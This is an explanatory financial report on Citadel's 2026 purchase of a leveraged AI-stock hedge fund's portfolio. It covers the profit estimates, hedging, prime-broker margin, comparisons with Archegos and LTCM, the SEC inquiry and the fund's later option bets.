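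The losing bids would be better evidence of where in the range the price fell than Citadel's later profit, since the stocks might just as easily have dropped on Thursday. If Jane Street offered $89, competition had pushed Citadel close to the most that any other firm would pay. If the next best offer was $80, Citadel paid far more than it needed to, perhaps because it feared that Aschenbrenner would sell the Anthropic shares instead. In either case the fund took the best bid it had. But with only three firms competing, and one night for Aschenbrenner to find a fourth, that bid could still have been well below what the stocks were worth to Citadel.

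## What Citadel did with the portfolio and what it earned

The stocks Citadel had just bought jumped when the market opened on Thursday 30 July. SanDisk closed up 26% and Micron 18%, while the PHLX chip index rose 8.2%, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall St ends sharply higher, lifted by Microsoft gains* (2026). CoreWeave was up 23.5% by mid-afternoon, according to finanzen.at's *Why CoreWeave Stock Is Jumping* (2026). 杨 puts SanDisk's gain at nearly 30% by 5 August. The Daily Upside reported that CoreWeave rose 47% and SK Hynix 19% over five trading sessions.

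The table shows SanDisk's share price over time. The three approximate prices are the 30 June price adjusted by the published percentage moves. The last price comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *SanDisk Surges Nearly 15% in a Single Session to $1,541* (2026).

| Date | SanDisk share price |
|---|---|
| 30 June | $2,274 |
| 29 July | about $1,020 |
| 30 July | about $1,290 |
| 5 August | about $1,320 |
| 13 August, midday | $1,542 |

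By 13 August, SanDisk's share price was about 50% higher than just before the sale but still about a third lower than at the end of June.

### Why the stocks rebounded

Removing a forced seller can raise a stock's price even if nothing changes at the company. Suppose a stock would normally trade at $100, but everyone knows that a fund must sell a large holding next week and expects the sale to push the price to $80. Few people will pay $100 today for something they can soon buy for $80, so the price drops before the fund has sold anything. If a patient buyer then takes over the whole holding, investors who were waiting for the lower price start buying, traders who had shorted the stock buy it back, and the price moves towards $100. It may not reach $100, because the new owner will probably sell too, but without a margin call the new owner can spread its sales over weeks.

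Webull, a trading platform, explains Thursday's rally this way. But Microsoft had published results after Wednesday's close that addressed the main worry behind the July sell-off. Its cloud business had grown 43% in a year, and the company forecast more growth than analysts expected and said it would keep generating cash despite its spending on AI. Its shares rose more than 15%, adding $450bn to its value, the largest one-day gain by any company in Wall Street's history. *Stock Market Update* (2026), Briefing.com's summary of the day, attributes the rally mostly to Microsoft and to Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment whose shares rose 18%. It treats the fund's forced sale as a possible second cause.

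A rough calculation supports that order. On the morning of 30 July, a large chip-stock fund was down 27% for the month and SanDisk was down 55%, so it had moved about twice as much as the sector. If SanDisk also rose twice as much, the index's 8.2% gain would explain about 17 points of its 26% rise and leave 9 for other causes, such as the end of the forced selling. The same method leaves about 7 of Micron's 18 points unexplained. This split is imprecise because relief about the fund may also have lifted the whole index.

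Stocks that the fund had never disclosed owning also rallied, as SpotGamma found with Cipher Mining. Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*, takes such a rally as a sign that the threat of forced selling had passed. That could be right if traders had feared that other indebted funds would have to sell similar stocks. But Microsoft's results would also have raised the share price of a company the fund had never owned, so either could explain the rally.

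Later gains had even less to do with the sale. In early August, strong results from the software company Palantir revived interest in AI stocks, according to Axios' *Investors can't stop believing* (2026), and Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reaffirmed their plans to spend heavily on data centres. On one day in mid-August, CoreWeave rose 19% and Nebius 34% after both beat forecasts, The Standard reports. Inflation figures released that day also made a US interest rate rise look less likely.

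### How much Citadel made

Citadel's flagship fund, Wellington, was up only about 0.45% for July before the last week. It finished July up 5.94%, its best month since 2022, and was up about 12% for the year. Citadel's equities fund rose about 14% and its tactical trading fund about 11%, the best month ever for each. Other funds that had bet on AI lost money. Whale Rock's main hedge fund fell 21.7%, and Turion, a fund at Point72 that trades AI hardware and chip stocks, fell 11.4%.

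Most of the profit appeared in July's results, even though Citadel had barely begun to sell, because a hedge fund values its listed stocks at the market price every day. If it buys a share for $90 and the share closes at $110, it books a $20 gain that evening.

Citadel hasn't published its profit on the deal, and Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen couldn't determine it in their 31 July report for Reuters. But the returns and the size of the portfolio each allow an estimate.

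Wellington's gain rose from 0.45% to 5.94% over the week, a return of about 5.5%. If all $71bn that Citadel manages had earned that much, the week's profit would have been $3.9bn. The profit from the portfolio could be lower, because some of Citadel's funds may not have taken part and its other teams may also have made money that week. Those teams would usually add little in a week, since Wellington had averaged only about 1% a month in the first half of the year. The profit could also be higher, because the equities and tactical funds did better than Wellington and hedge funds usually report returns after fees.

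The second estimate is based on the portfolio's value, assuming that the stocks were worth $16bn at Wednesday's close and that Citadel paid 10% less, or $14.4bn.

| Average rise in the stocks by 31 July | Gain from the discount | Gain from the rebound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.6bn | none | $1.6bn |
| 10% | $1.6bn | $1.6bn | $3.2bn |
| 20% | $1.6bn | $3.2bn | $4.8bn |

The gains in SanDisk, Micron and CoreWeave suggest the portfolio rose around 20%, but several things would have reduced Citadel's profit. Any software shorts in the package lost money if software stocks rose. *从“AI股神”抄底的“带血筹码”，Citadel已卖掉80%！* (李 and 杨, 2026) also lists positions in Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. The fund held puts on all three in March, and if the positions Citadel took over were puts, the rally reduced their value. Citadel may also have hedged. If it shorted $8bn of chip-stock funds before the market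 opened, an 8.2% rise cost it about $0.65bn.

A profit of $3bn to $4.5bn would be consistent with both estimates. If the profit was $3.9bn, $1.6bn of it, or about 40%, came from the discount and $2.3bn came from the rebound. An unhedged $16bn portfolio would earn $2.3bn from a rise of about 14%.

The least certain assumption is the starting price. Microsoft's results came out before the two sides signed, so they could probably see that AI stocks would open higher. If they applied the 10% discount to prices from early Thursday morning instead of Wednesday's close, Situational Awareness got some of the rebound and Citadel earned less.

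Citadel's planned year-end payout provides a check on the other estimates. Hedgeweek's *Citadel to return $3.5bn to investors after flagship gains 15.3%* (2026) reports that Citadel expects to pay out about half of its investors' net profits for 2026, or roughly $3.5bn, which implies net profits of about $7bn. Wellington was up 15.3% for the year by the end of October, and a little over a third of that gain came in the last week of July. A third of $7bn is about $2.3bn. This figure should be lower than the other estimates because it is after fees and may leave out the money that Griffin and his partners have in the funds.

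Wellington's gains after July also suggest that Citadel didn't lose the profit while it was selling. Risk.net named Citadel its hedge fund of the year on 24 November, and *Hedge fund of the year* states that the firm unwound the positions "at a profit" but doesn't give an amount.

### Griffin's letter and what "risk" means

On 21 August, Griffin told investors that Citadel had shed more than 80% of the "aggregate risk" it had taken on from Situational Awareness. It had made almost 100 block trades worth more than $4bn, including the year's largest in each of ten stocks.

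Griffin's claim was about risk, but Hedgeweek and Knab both reported it as a sale of 80% of the portfolio. Eighty percent of $16bn is nearly $13bn, about three times the value of the block trades. Citadel may have sold the rest in ordinary trading, or it may have kept a lot of the stock and hedged it. 李 and 杨 put the whole purchase at a little over $4bn, which avoids this gap but contradicts the $16bn in most other reports.

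Hedging lets an investor lower risk without selling. Shorting a chip-stock fund would protect Citadel if the whole sector fell, but not if SanDisk did worse than other chip companies.

How much risk a hedge removes depends on how closely the portfolio follows whatever Citadel shorts. Statisticians measure this with the correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two things move in perfect proportion and 0 when their moves are unrelated. If risk means the typical size of the daily swings, the best possible hedge leaves this share of it:

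√(1 − ρ²)

Citadel can then sell part of the hedged portfolio to reduce the risk further.

| Correlation with the hedge | Risk left after hedging | Share of stocks it must sell to cut risk by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 100% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 36% |
| 0.98 | 20% | none |

A correlation of 0.98 is implausible for a portfolio so concentrated in a few memory makers, data-centre companies and bitcoin miners. At a correlation of 0.9, Citadel could have achieved the 80% cut in risk that Griffin described by selling a little over half of the stocks, or about $8.7bn, and hedging the rest. The block trades covered only about a quarter of the portfolio, so Citadel almost certainly sold shares in other ways too. Nobody outside the firm can be more precise, because Griffin didn't define aggregate risk. Citadel might measure it by the loss in a bad scenario,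 for example, instead of by daily swings.

Hedging is routine at Citadel. Risk.net gave the firm the same award for its 2022 results, and that article, also called *Hedge fund of the year*, describes the job of Citadel's stock pickers as neutralising market-wide risks. They try to profit when one company does better than another, whichever way the market goes.

A trading firm unwinding a portfolio like this usually hedges first, because it can short an index fund in minutes but needs days to sell a large stake in a small company. It then looks for positions that its own teams want to keep or that offset ones they already hold. If one team is short $50m of Micron and the new portfolio contains $50m of Micron stock, the firm has no net exposure to Micron and can close both positions without affecting the market price.

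The firm offers many of the larger holdings as blocks. A pension fund that wants $40m of CoreWeave stock can buy it all at once at an agreed price, usually slightly below the market, instead of pushing the price up by buying a little at a time. The average size of Citadel's block trades was about $40m. The firm sells the rest in small amounts during normal trading.

It also has to shrink the hedge as it sells. If it owns $100 of stocks against a $100 short and sells $60 of the stocks without reducing the short, it is left with a $60 bet on falling prices. That bet would have lost a lot of money in August, when AI stocks were rising.

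### Whether Citadel sold too early

Bawa points out that the stocks kept rising after Citadel sold them. SanDisk rose about another 20% between the close on 30 July and 13 August. If Citadel had sold or fully hedged half of the portfolio before that half rose by as much, it missed about $1.6bn in gains, as much as it had made from the discount.

That doesn't make selling a mistake. Once Citadel had its discount, keeping $1bn of SanDisk stock was the same bet as buying $1bn of it at that day's price. Keeping the stock made sense only if Citadel thought SanDisk was a better investment than anything else it could do with the money, however little it had paid for the shares.

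The bet would also have been very large. AI stocks had been moving about 6% a day, and at that rate a $16bn portfolio gains or loses nearly $1bn in a typical day. That is about 1.4% of everything Citadel manages, more than Wellington had been earning in an average month. *Hedge fund of the year*, an award article from another year, quotes a Citadel executive named Welsh as saying "we don't get too concentrated in any one dimension". Griffin described on a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026 how he thinks about the worst case and asks, "Can I tolerate that loss?"

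Whether Citadel would have made more by waiting also depends on when it eventually sold. AI stocks fell again in October, when Wellington gained 1.7%.

In the August letter, Griffin presented the quick exit as the plan: "Our ability to distribute this risk was central to our investment thesis." Bawa argues that this proves investors were wrong on 30 July to read the purchase as a vote of confidence in AI stocks. The letter can't prove what Griffin intended at the time, because he wrote it three weeks later, after the trade had worked. But Bawa is probably right about the plan, because a firm that limits its bets on any one sector was unlikely to keep $16bn of AI stocks for long.

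### Amaranth, Sowood and Long-Term Capital Management

Griffin had been buying from failing hedge funds for twenty years. In 2006, Citadel and JPMorgan took over the energy trades of Amaranth, which had lost $6.4bn on natural gas. On the day the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, Griffin had chartered a jet to send executives to interview its traders and analysts. The people he hired helped build Citadel's commodities business, which probably made it easier for the firm to value Amaranth's positions at short notice.

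In 2007 Sowood Capital, a $3bn fund, lost heavily in credit markets. It transferred part of its portfolio to Citadel, according to Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues, or most of it, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s crisis investing playbook back in focus after AI hedge fund rescue*. Sowood's founder, Jeffrey Larson, told clients that Citadel had "offered the only immediate and comprehensive solution". Amaranth and Sowood both closed, but Situational Awareness stayed open, with no debt and its stake in Anthropic intact.

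Citadel took a different approach with Melvin Capital in 2021, when it and Point72 put $2.75bn into the fund instead of buying its positions. Melvin had shorted the video game retailer GameStop and lost heavily when small investors drove the price up. Melvin shut down the next year, though Citadel reportedly avoided a loss. A firm that buys a struggling fund's positions can hedge and sell them itself instead of relying on the fund's manager.

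The attempt to buy Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 shows how such a deal can fail even when the buyer has plenty of money. The fund began the year with about $4.7bn of equity and more than $100bn of assets, and by September it had lost most of the equity. It was too leveraged to sell its assets at a 10% discount, because the loss would have exceeded all the equity it had ever had. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, together with Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG, instead offered to buy the fund for $250m and add $3.75bn of capital, and gave its head, John Meriwether, about an hour to decide.

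Meriwether replied that he couldn't accept without his partners' consent, and the offer lapsed. Fourteen banks and brokerages, brought together by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then put in about $3.6bn and took 90% of the fund. Aschenbrenner's deal was easier to sign because he was selling part of a portfolio, mostly ordinary listed stock, and not the whole business.

Griffin and four senior colleagues at Citadel stayed up all night checking what the fund owned and how easily they could sell it, according to Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues. The group included the head of equity quantitative research, who could help estimate how the positions would behave together, and the chief legal officer. Citadel's risk systems mattered as much as the all-night work, because a bidder that can't tell overnight how much of a portfolio it can hedge has to assume the worst and bid low, as Millennium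 may have done.

The buyer also needs billions of dollars by the next morning. Citadel returns large profits to investors rather than keeping them in its funds in case a rival collapses, and it paid out about $33bn between 2017 and 2025. A hedge fund can still be ready to buy if it leaves some of its borrowing capacity unused. If it has $70bn of equity and its banks would finance another $15bn of stocks, it can buy a portfolio the size of Aschenbrenner's without selling anything. A fund that has already borrowed up to its limit can't bid, even if it is sure the stocks are underpriced.

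## The banks that lent the money and the regulators' response

By late September 2026, Goldman Sachs had earned more than $200m in fees that year from Situational Awareness, its largest hedge fund client in prime brokerage. Hedgeweek's *Goldman earned fees of over $200m from Situational Awareness*, citing a Financial Times report, places the fund among the biggest clients of Goldman's trading division, alongside Citadel and Millennium.

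In March the fund listed two prime brokers, Goldman and Bank of America. At the end of July Sosnick and Ghose also named JPMorgan Chase, and reports of the SEC's subpoenas in August added Citigroup. If those lists are complete, the fund doubled its number of lenders within months. Nobody has published how much each bank lent.

### What a prime broker earns

A prime broker charges clients more interest than it pays. If it borrows $100m at 4% and lends it to a fund at 5%, it keeps $1m a year. It also charges for carrying out trades and for supplying the shares that a fund sells short. Sometimes one client's position helps finance another's. If one fund has bought Micron stock with a loan and another wants to short Micron, the broker can lend the first fund's shares to the second and use the cash from the short sale to finance the first fund's loan. The broker then earns money from both funds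 and needs to borrow very little.

Most of Goldman's $200m probably didn't come from interest. At a margin of one percentage point, Goldman alone would have had to lend the fund about $34bn to earn that much from January to July, but the fund's total debt at the end of June was probably nearer $15bn. Much of the rest may have come from swaps, options and frequent trading.

These earnings grow with the client's borrowing. Sosnick points out that when stocks rise, the collateral is worth more, so the fund can borrow more. The bank risks a loss if the collateral turns out to be worth less than the loan. If Goldman had lent the fund $7bn, a 3% shortfall would have cost it $210m and wiped out its fees for the year.

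### How a bank sets margin

A prime broker's margin requirements determine how much of its own cash a hedge fund must put into each purchase, as O'Reilly's *The Quick and the Dead* explains. US rules set a minimum. For an ordinary margin loan, the minimum is half the price of the stock, which limits leverage to 2. Large investors can instead use portfolio margin, which bases the minimum on how much the broker calculates the whole portfolio would lose in a sharp market move. For a single stock, the standard test is a 15% fall, which allows leverage of up to about 6.7. Swaps have their own rules. The bank can always ask for more than the minimum.

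To decide how much more, the bank needs to know how far the price could fall before it finished selling. A rough version of the calculation is

margin ≈ 2.3 × (typical daily move in the price) × √(days needed to sell)

If price moves follow a bell curve, this covers the bank in about 99 cases out of 100.

| Days needed to sell | Stock moves 2% a day | 4% a day | 6% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 14% |
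| 4 | 9% | 19% | 28% |
| 10 | 15% | 29% | 44% |

AI stocks were moving about 6% a day in July. A bank that applied this rule strictly would have required three times as much margin as when the same stocks moved 2% a day, adding to the spiral of forced selling.

The rule also goes wrong when a fund has several lenders. Suppose a fund's holding in one stock would take ten days to sell and the stock moves 4% a day. A single lender would ask for 29% margin. If the fund divides the holding equally among five banks, each bank sees a position it could sell in two days and asks for 13%. But if the fund fails, all five would sell at once, and together they would hold less than half the margin they need.

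Funds have good reasons to use more than one bank. The banks compete on price, no single bank can cut off all of a fund's credit, and none sees the fund's whole strategy. A bank can ask a client how much it has borrowed elsewhere and what its largest positions are, but it can't easily check the answers.

### Loans and swaps

No public account shows how much of the fund's borrowing was ordinary loans, but 龙 reported that the fund held much of its exposure through total return swaps. Swaps and loans pose similar risks to the bank. In a swap, the bank promises to pay the client the gains on a stock and usually buys the stock itself, so if the client can't pay the losses, the bank is left with shares that have fallen. Unlike with a loan, the bank holds the shares in its own name and so appears to be their owner.

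Banks had been doing much more of this business. *US G-Sibs’ mark-to-market equity derivatives liabilities top $200bn* (Mok, 2026) reports that the amount the biggest US banks owed on equity derivatives, which include swaps and options, rose by a record $105bn in one quarter to more than $200bn, with the largest increase at Goldman. A bank owes its swap clients money when their stocks go up, so a boom in AI stocks would produce such a rise. The figure covers all the banks' clients.

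### The comparison with Archegos

Semafor called the sale to Citadel "an AI-age sequel to the Archegos fiasco". Archegos Capital Management, a family office (a firm that invests one family's money) run by Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021. The figures for Situational Awareness in the table include the earlier estimates based on its reported size and losses.

| | Archegos, March 2021 | Situational Awareness, July 2026 |
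|---|---|---|
| Equity at the peak | about $36bn | about $30bn |
| Total positions | about $160bn | about $45bn |
| Share of one company | over half of ViacomCBS's freely traded stock | 8.2% of Core Scientific (in March) |
| Lenders | at least eight banks | four known banks |
| Who sold the stocks | the banks | the fund |
| Lenders' losses | more than $10bn | none reported |

Aschenbrenner and Hwang both made concentrated bets with borrowed money, but Hwang's positions were much larger relative to the companies he invested in. They were also much better hidden. He bought mostly through swaps, which don't appear in a 13F filing, and Archegos, as a family office, was exempt from registering as an investment adviser under US rules. Each bank knew only what Archegos held with that bank, plus whatever Hwang's staff told it. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, on charges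 that included lying to the banks about his portfolio. Nobody has publicly accused Aschenbrenner of lying to his lenders.

Credit Suisse let its protection shrink as Archegos's positions rose in value. The bank, which was earning less than $20m a year from the relationship, had accepted margin of about 7.5% on many of Hwang's swaps and fixed the dollar amount at the start. If a $100 position doubled, the bank still held only $7.50 against $200, or less than 4%. It also owed Archegos the $100 gain, which Hwang could withdraw and use as margin for new bets. According to the bank's own inquiry, it paid Archegos $2.4bn in nine days that March, most of it gains of this kind.

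On 22 March 2021 ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares, and its stock roughly halved by the end of the week. On Thursday Hwang asked his banks not to sell his positions yet. A lender has little to gain from waiting and can lose a great deal by selling after the other banks. Fortune's *Busted for insider trading* (2021) reports that the lenders forced Archegos to sell more than $20bn of stock on Friday. Goldman emailed clients that night to say it had been one of the sellers, and listed $10.5bn of trades.

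Goldman got out with no significant loss, which Ghose thinks was as much luck as skill. Credit Suisse sold late and lost about $5.5bn, around 300 times its annual fees from Archegos. Nomura lost about $2.9bn, and Morgan Stanley and UBS lost about $0.9bn each. Semafor writes that the episode "started the clock on Credit Suisse's downfall". UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, after other scandals and a run by its depositors.

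### Why the lenders got their money back

No bank has reported a loss on Situational Awareness. Goldman's revenue from equities in July to September, the period in which a loss would have appeared, rose 72% from a year earlier to $6.44bn, helped by demand for financing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs Q3 2026* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs beats quarterly profit estimates on equities strength* (2026) attributes the increase to volatile markets linked to the conflict in the Middle East.

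Parmar and colleagues write that the fund faced a "barrage of margin calls" in July. bitfinance reported that the fund had met them all by the Wednesday before the sale. As long as a fund meets its margin calls, its banks usually have no right to seize the collateral. Once it misses one, they can sell the collateral or wait for more money. Sosnick notes that some brokers don't wait, and hints that his own employer, Interactive Brokers, is one of them. But a bank that holds very large positions as collateral may do better by giving the client time to find a buyer.

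Citadel's purchase also ended the danger that the banks would race each other to sell. The banks had to approve the deal, and it allowed the fund to repay all of them together, so none had to trust the others not to sell first. In 2021, Archegos's banks discussed selling its positions in an orderly way, but they had no buyer like Citadel and no binding agreement.

How close the banks came to losing money depends on which assets they could have claimed. The rough estimate made earlier puts the fund's debt just before the sale at about $14.4bn, and the stocks it then sold were worth $16bn. If the banks had a claim only on those stocks, the stocks could have fallen 10% before they were worth less than the debt. But a prime broker normally has a claim on the whole fund, which had about $10bn of other investments. In that case, the fund's total assets of $26bn could have fallen about 45% before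 they were worth less than the debt.

If AI stocks had dropped another 10% that Thursday before the two sides signed, the $16bn of stocks would have been worth $14.4bn, and at a 10% discount the fund would have received about $13bn. It would have needed another $1.4bn to repay the banks. It could have raised that from its Anthropic stake, worth about $5bn, but only with Anthropic's approval and probably at a discount. The banks would most likely still have recovered everything, though perhaps not that week.

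The lenders' controls deserve some of the credit. Semafor reports that some banks tightened their risk limits because of Archegos, and the fund's lenders made their margin calls while it still had plenty of equity. But if NDTV is right that some banks were willing to lend four to five times the fund's capital, those banks were less cautious than this suggests, because July's falls would have wiped out a fund that borrowed that much. The banks were safer than Archegos's lenders largely because Aschenbrenner had borrowed less across the whole fund and owned assets that he had not bought on credit. Citadel's bid then removed the need to sell those assets quickly at an uncertain price.

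JPMorgan nevertheless notified the fund that it was ending their lending relationship because of the losses, a source told Reuters on 11 September, according to KSL's *JPMorgan curbed lending to Situational Awareness after AI losses, source says*. Goldman, Citigroup and Bank of America remained active brokers for the fund, which had also begun working with a smaller firm, Clear Street. JPMorgan gave up little business at the time, since Aschenbrenner had already told investors that the fund would stop borrowing. JPMorgan's decision became more of an obstacle when he later considered borrowing again.

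### The SEC inquiry

On 24 August the New York Times reported that the SEC had subpoenaed the fund's banks. According to *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026), the SEC wanted to know when the fund had made its trades and what the fund and the banks had told each other about its borrowing. The SEC also told the banks to preserve any information they held on the fund. The four banks and the SEC declined to comment.

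The SEC has accused no one of wrongdoing, and no charges had been reported by the end of November. The inquiry was still at the information-gathering stage, according to a source cited by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *美监管机构传唤华尔街大行 调查暴亏的AI对冲基金Situational Awareness* (2026). Parmar and colleagues note that an SEC inquiry doesn't mean a firm is the focus of an investigation, and that it can end without enforcement action. The fund replied that regulators could be expected to examine funds that are well known or have had very large gains or losses, and promised to cooperate "to the fullest extent".

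The SEC hasn't explained why it wants these records. Messages about borrowing would show whether the fund described its debts accurately to its lenders, which Archegos did not do. The times of the trades would help show whether anyone who knew about the fund's margin calls traded on that knowledge before the fund sold. Prime brokers are well placed to know when a client is in trouble, and they also do business with that client's rivals.

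### What regulators can already see

Regulators receive much more information about hedge funds than the public does. Managers with at least $1.5bn in hedge funds file a confidential report, Form PF, every quarter. It covers how much their funds have borrowed, who the main lenders are and how quickly the funds could sell their assets. But managers have 60 days to file, so Aschenbrenner's report on his position at the end of June wasn't due until a month after he had sold most of his stocks.

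In 2023 the SEC amended Form PF to require managers of large hedge funds to report within 72 hours if a fund loses 20% of its value in ten business days, can't meet a margin call, or loses a prime broker in certain circumstances. Situational Awareness almost certainly met the first condition, because it lost 67% in July. The month had 22 trading days, and a fund that never lost 20% in ten consecutive days could have lost at most about 49%. Chip stocks had already fallen 18% by 17 July, so the SEC should have received a report well before the fund's troubles became public.

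The SEC can also see swaps on individual stocks, which firms have had to report to central databases since November 2021, eight months after Archegos failed. It can look up who is on each side of a trade, so in principle it can add up one fund's swaps across every bank. The banks can't do that, and the public sees the trades without names. None of these records includes the fund's conversations with its lenders, which may be why the SEC issued subpoenas.

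In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring investors to disclose publicly, by the next business day, swaps on one company's stock that exceeded $300m or, in some cases, 5% of its shares. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, leaving no public disclosure requirement of that kind. At the end of June 2026 the fund had more than $5bn in SanDisk and a similar amount in Micron. If it held even a tenth of either position through swaps, the proposed rule would have required it to disclose them.

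Under such a rule, each bank would have known how much the fund owed elsewhere, at least on its biggest bets, but every rival would also have known which stocks the fund might have to sell. Traders already seem to have worked out much of that from old 13F filings, and a daily list would have made it easier. The case for publishing is stronger with someone like Hwang, whose lenders had badly underestimated his positions, than with Aschenbrenner, whose lenders knew about his troubles before the public did.

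### Central banks and Congress

Jane Street's losses worried central banks more directly. The trading firm lost a reported $15bn in July on its own AI positions and its exposure to Situational Awareness. In September the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were asking banks about their exposure to trading firms including Jane Street and Citadel Securities, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures*.

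The regulators asked in particular how exposures change during the day. If a bank checks a client's collateral only each evening, its figures can be badly out of date by noon the next day. SK Hynix fell 14.7% on 28 July, which would have wiped out nearly all of a 15% margin posted against the stock that morning. The Bank of England had already been examining how quickly London prime brokers were increasing their lending against Asian stocks.

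Jane Street's losses point to another weakness in how banks set margin. A bank may hold enough collateral from Jane Street and from Situational Awareness when it assesses each client separately. But Jane Street owned AI stocks as well as part of the fund, so the same fall in prices hurt both clients. The bank would then have to sell the same stocks to recover both loans while other lenders were selling them too.

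Banks do much more of this lending than they did a few years ago. Hedge funds' gross leverage was roughly eight times their net assets, according to an S&P Global analysis of four large banks reported by Hedgeweek. That figure counts long and short positions, and funds that make very large, low-risk bets on government bonds push up the average. EconoTimes' *Largest US banks' trading assets near $3.7 trillion, St. Louis Fed says* (2026) reports that trading assets at the eight biggest US banks had grown almost 50% since the end of 2024. Trading assets include the shares that banks buy to cover clients' swaps, but also bonds and much else, so the total doesn't show how much banks have lent against AI stocks.

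Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was preparing in November to question the heads of the big banks, according to Common Dreams' *Wall Street CEOs Told to ‘Preserve Their Documents’* (2026). One of her aims is to cap credit card interest rates. It is too early to know whether she will also take up lending to hedge funds.

### Whether the rules should be tighter

One argument that the existing system worked is that the losses fell on the fund's investors, who were institutions and wealthy people who had agreed to take large risks. The lenders were repaid, and governments spent nothing. The banks' demands for cash also made Aschenbrenner cut his positions while the fund still had equity. Strict limits on borrowing could make the next crash worse, because they would also restrict the firms able to buy from a desperate seller, which are mostly hedge funds. *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability*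 (2025), a review on the website of a hedge fund trade group, argues that hedge funds make markets more liquid and help correct mispriced stocks by trading against the crowd.

The main argument for tighter rules is that banks set margins to protect themselves. A bank that asks for 15% has no reason to count the losses that a forced sale would cause to other owners of the same stocks, who in this case included savers in South Korea and the United States. The fund's selling was probably a small part of the July crash, but other leveraged investors were selling too, and their banks had set margins in the same way. This is a good reason for regulators to set minimum margins above what a bank would choose, especially for large positions in volatile stocks.

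The system also depends on somebody being able to buy. An investor familiar with the deal told Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues, "There are only a few firms that could take down this much risk." One of the three bidders, Jane Street, was having a terrible month. If AI stocks had wiped out Citadel's profits too, the fund might have had no acceptable bid by Thursday morning, and each of its banks would have had to decide whether to sell before the others did.

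Regulators could give lenders more information without publishing it. The SEC could add up a client's swaps from the databases and tell each bank the client's total position in a stock, without naming the other banks. In 2021 that would have warned Credit Suisse that it was financing a small part of a much larger bet on ViacomCBS. The information could leak to traders, though, and it would leave out ordinary loans unless banks had to report those too. These reports probably would have made less difference in July 2026, when the fund's total debt was a smaller problem than how fast its stocks were falling.

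## What happened to the fund after the sale

By most reports the fund had about $10bn left on 31 July, most of it in private companies. Aschenbrenner told investors that it would keep investing in listed stocks, but without bank loans, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner commits to rebuilding after Situational Awareness suffers sharp July drawdown*. He took full responsibility for the losses and promised to change how he built the portfolio and managed its risks.

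Aschenbrenner was investing again within a week of the sale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a $400m bet on 6 August. The bet may have been on SharonAI, an Australian AI computing company, since the fund's stake in it was worth more than $440m at the end of September. Hedgeweek dates the fund's return to public markets to September, which is consistent with the August bet if that was a private deal.

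### The call options

In early September the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars on options, according to 杨 in *67%暴跌后卷土重来！AI投资明星Aschenbrenner重回市场，押注SK海力士、AMD等*. The reports name different companies. International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026), which is based on CNBC's reporting, lists AMD, Bloom Energy and CoreWeave. 杨 lists AMD, Bloom Energy, SK Hynix, SanDisk and Oracle. 金融界's *7月创对冲基金史上单只基金最大亏损后，Situational Awareness创始人重返市场重建科技股头寸、降低杠杆* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times's report, includes Intel. Several of these stocks had caused the fund's heavy losses in July.

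The fund mostly used flex options, whose buyers choose terms such as the expiry date and the price at which they can buy the shares. It needed a broker to arrange them and turned to Clear Street. Of its old brokers, only JPMorgan is known to have cut the fund off, so 金融界 overstates when it writes that nearly all of those relationships had broken down.

Charlie McElligott, a strategist at the bank Nomura, noticed a "mystery buyer" who paid $315m for call options on AI and chip stocks on 4 and 8 September. McElligott didn't identify the buyer, but it was probably Situational Awareness, because the dates and the amount match the reports about the fund.

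McElligott estimated the delta exposure of these calls at $1.1bn, meaning that for small price moves they gained or lost as much as $1.1bn of stock would. A 1% rise in the stocks would earn the buyer about $11m, or 3.5% of the $315m. This is similar to using 3.5 times leverage, except that the buyer owes nothing to a lender.

Suppose a stock costs $100 and a six-month call that lets you buy it at $100 costs $25. With $100, you could buy one share, borrow $300 and buy four shares, or buy four calls. The table shows your profit or loss after six months, ignoring interest.

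| What the stock does | One share | Four shares, $300 borrowed | Four calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to $150 | +$50 | +$200 | +$100 |
| Falls to $70, then rises to $150 | +$50 | −$100 | +$100 |
| Stays at $100 | $0 | $0 | −$100 |
| Falls to $70 and stays there | −$30 | −$100 | −$100 |

Options protect against the case in the second row. Someone who borrowed to buy the shares loses everything at $70, because the lender sells the shares before they recover. The owner of the calls has already paid in full, so no one can demand more money, and the calls still pay out when the stock reaches $150.

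The third row shows the cost of that protection. The stock hasn't fallen, but the calls expire worthless. The stock has to reach $125 within six months for their owner to break even. An investor who is right about AI but six months early can therefore lose the whole $100 without getting a margin call.

Call options can also lose value when the market becomes calmer, because traders pay less for them when they expect smaller price swings. By McElligott's figures, the buyer would lose $5.8m for each percentage-point fall in expected annual volatility. A drop from 90% to 80% would cost $58m, nearly a fifth of the price paid, even if the stocks didn't move.

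### The October sell-off

The fund's filing for 30 September shows call options on SanDisk, Bloom Energy, the data-centre company Nebius and an exchange-traded fund of memory stocks. It also shows shares in SharonAI and smaller holdings in CleanSpark ($39m), IREN ($21m), the bitcoin miner Bitdeer ($20m) and Fermi ($11m).

AI stocks then fell sharply. Hedgeweek reports that in October SharonAI lost 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%, as investors worried about valuations and how companies would pay for new data centres. SharonAI had fallen another 11% by mid-November.

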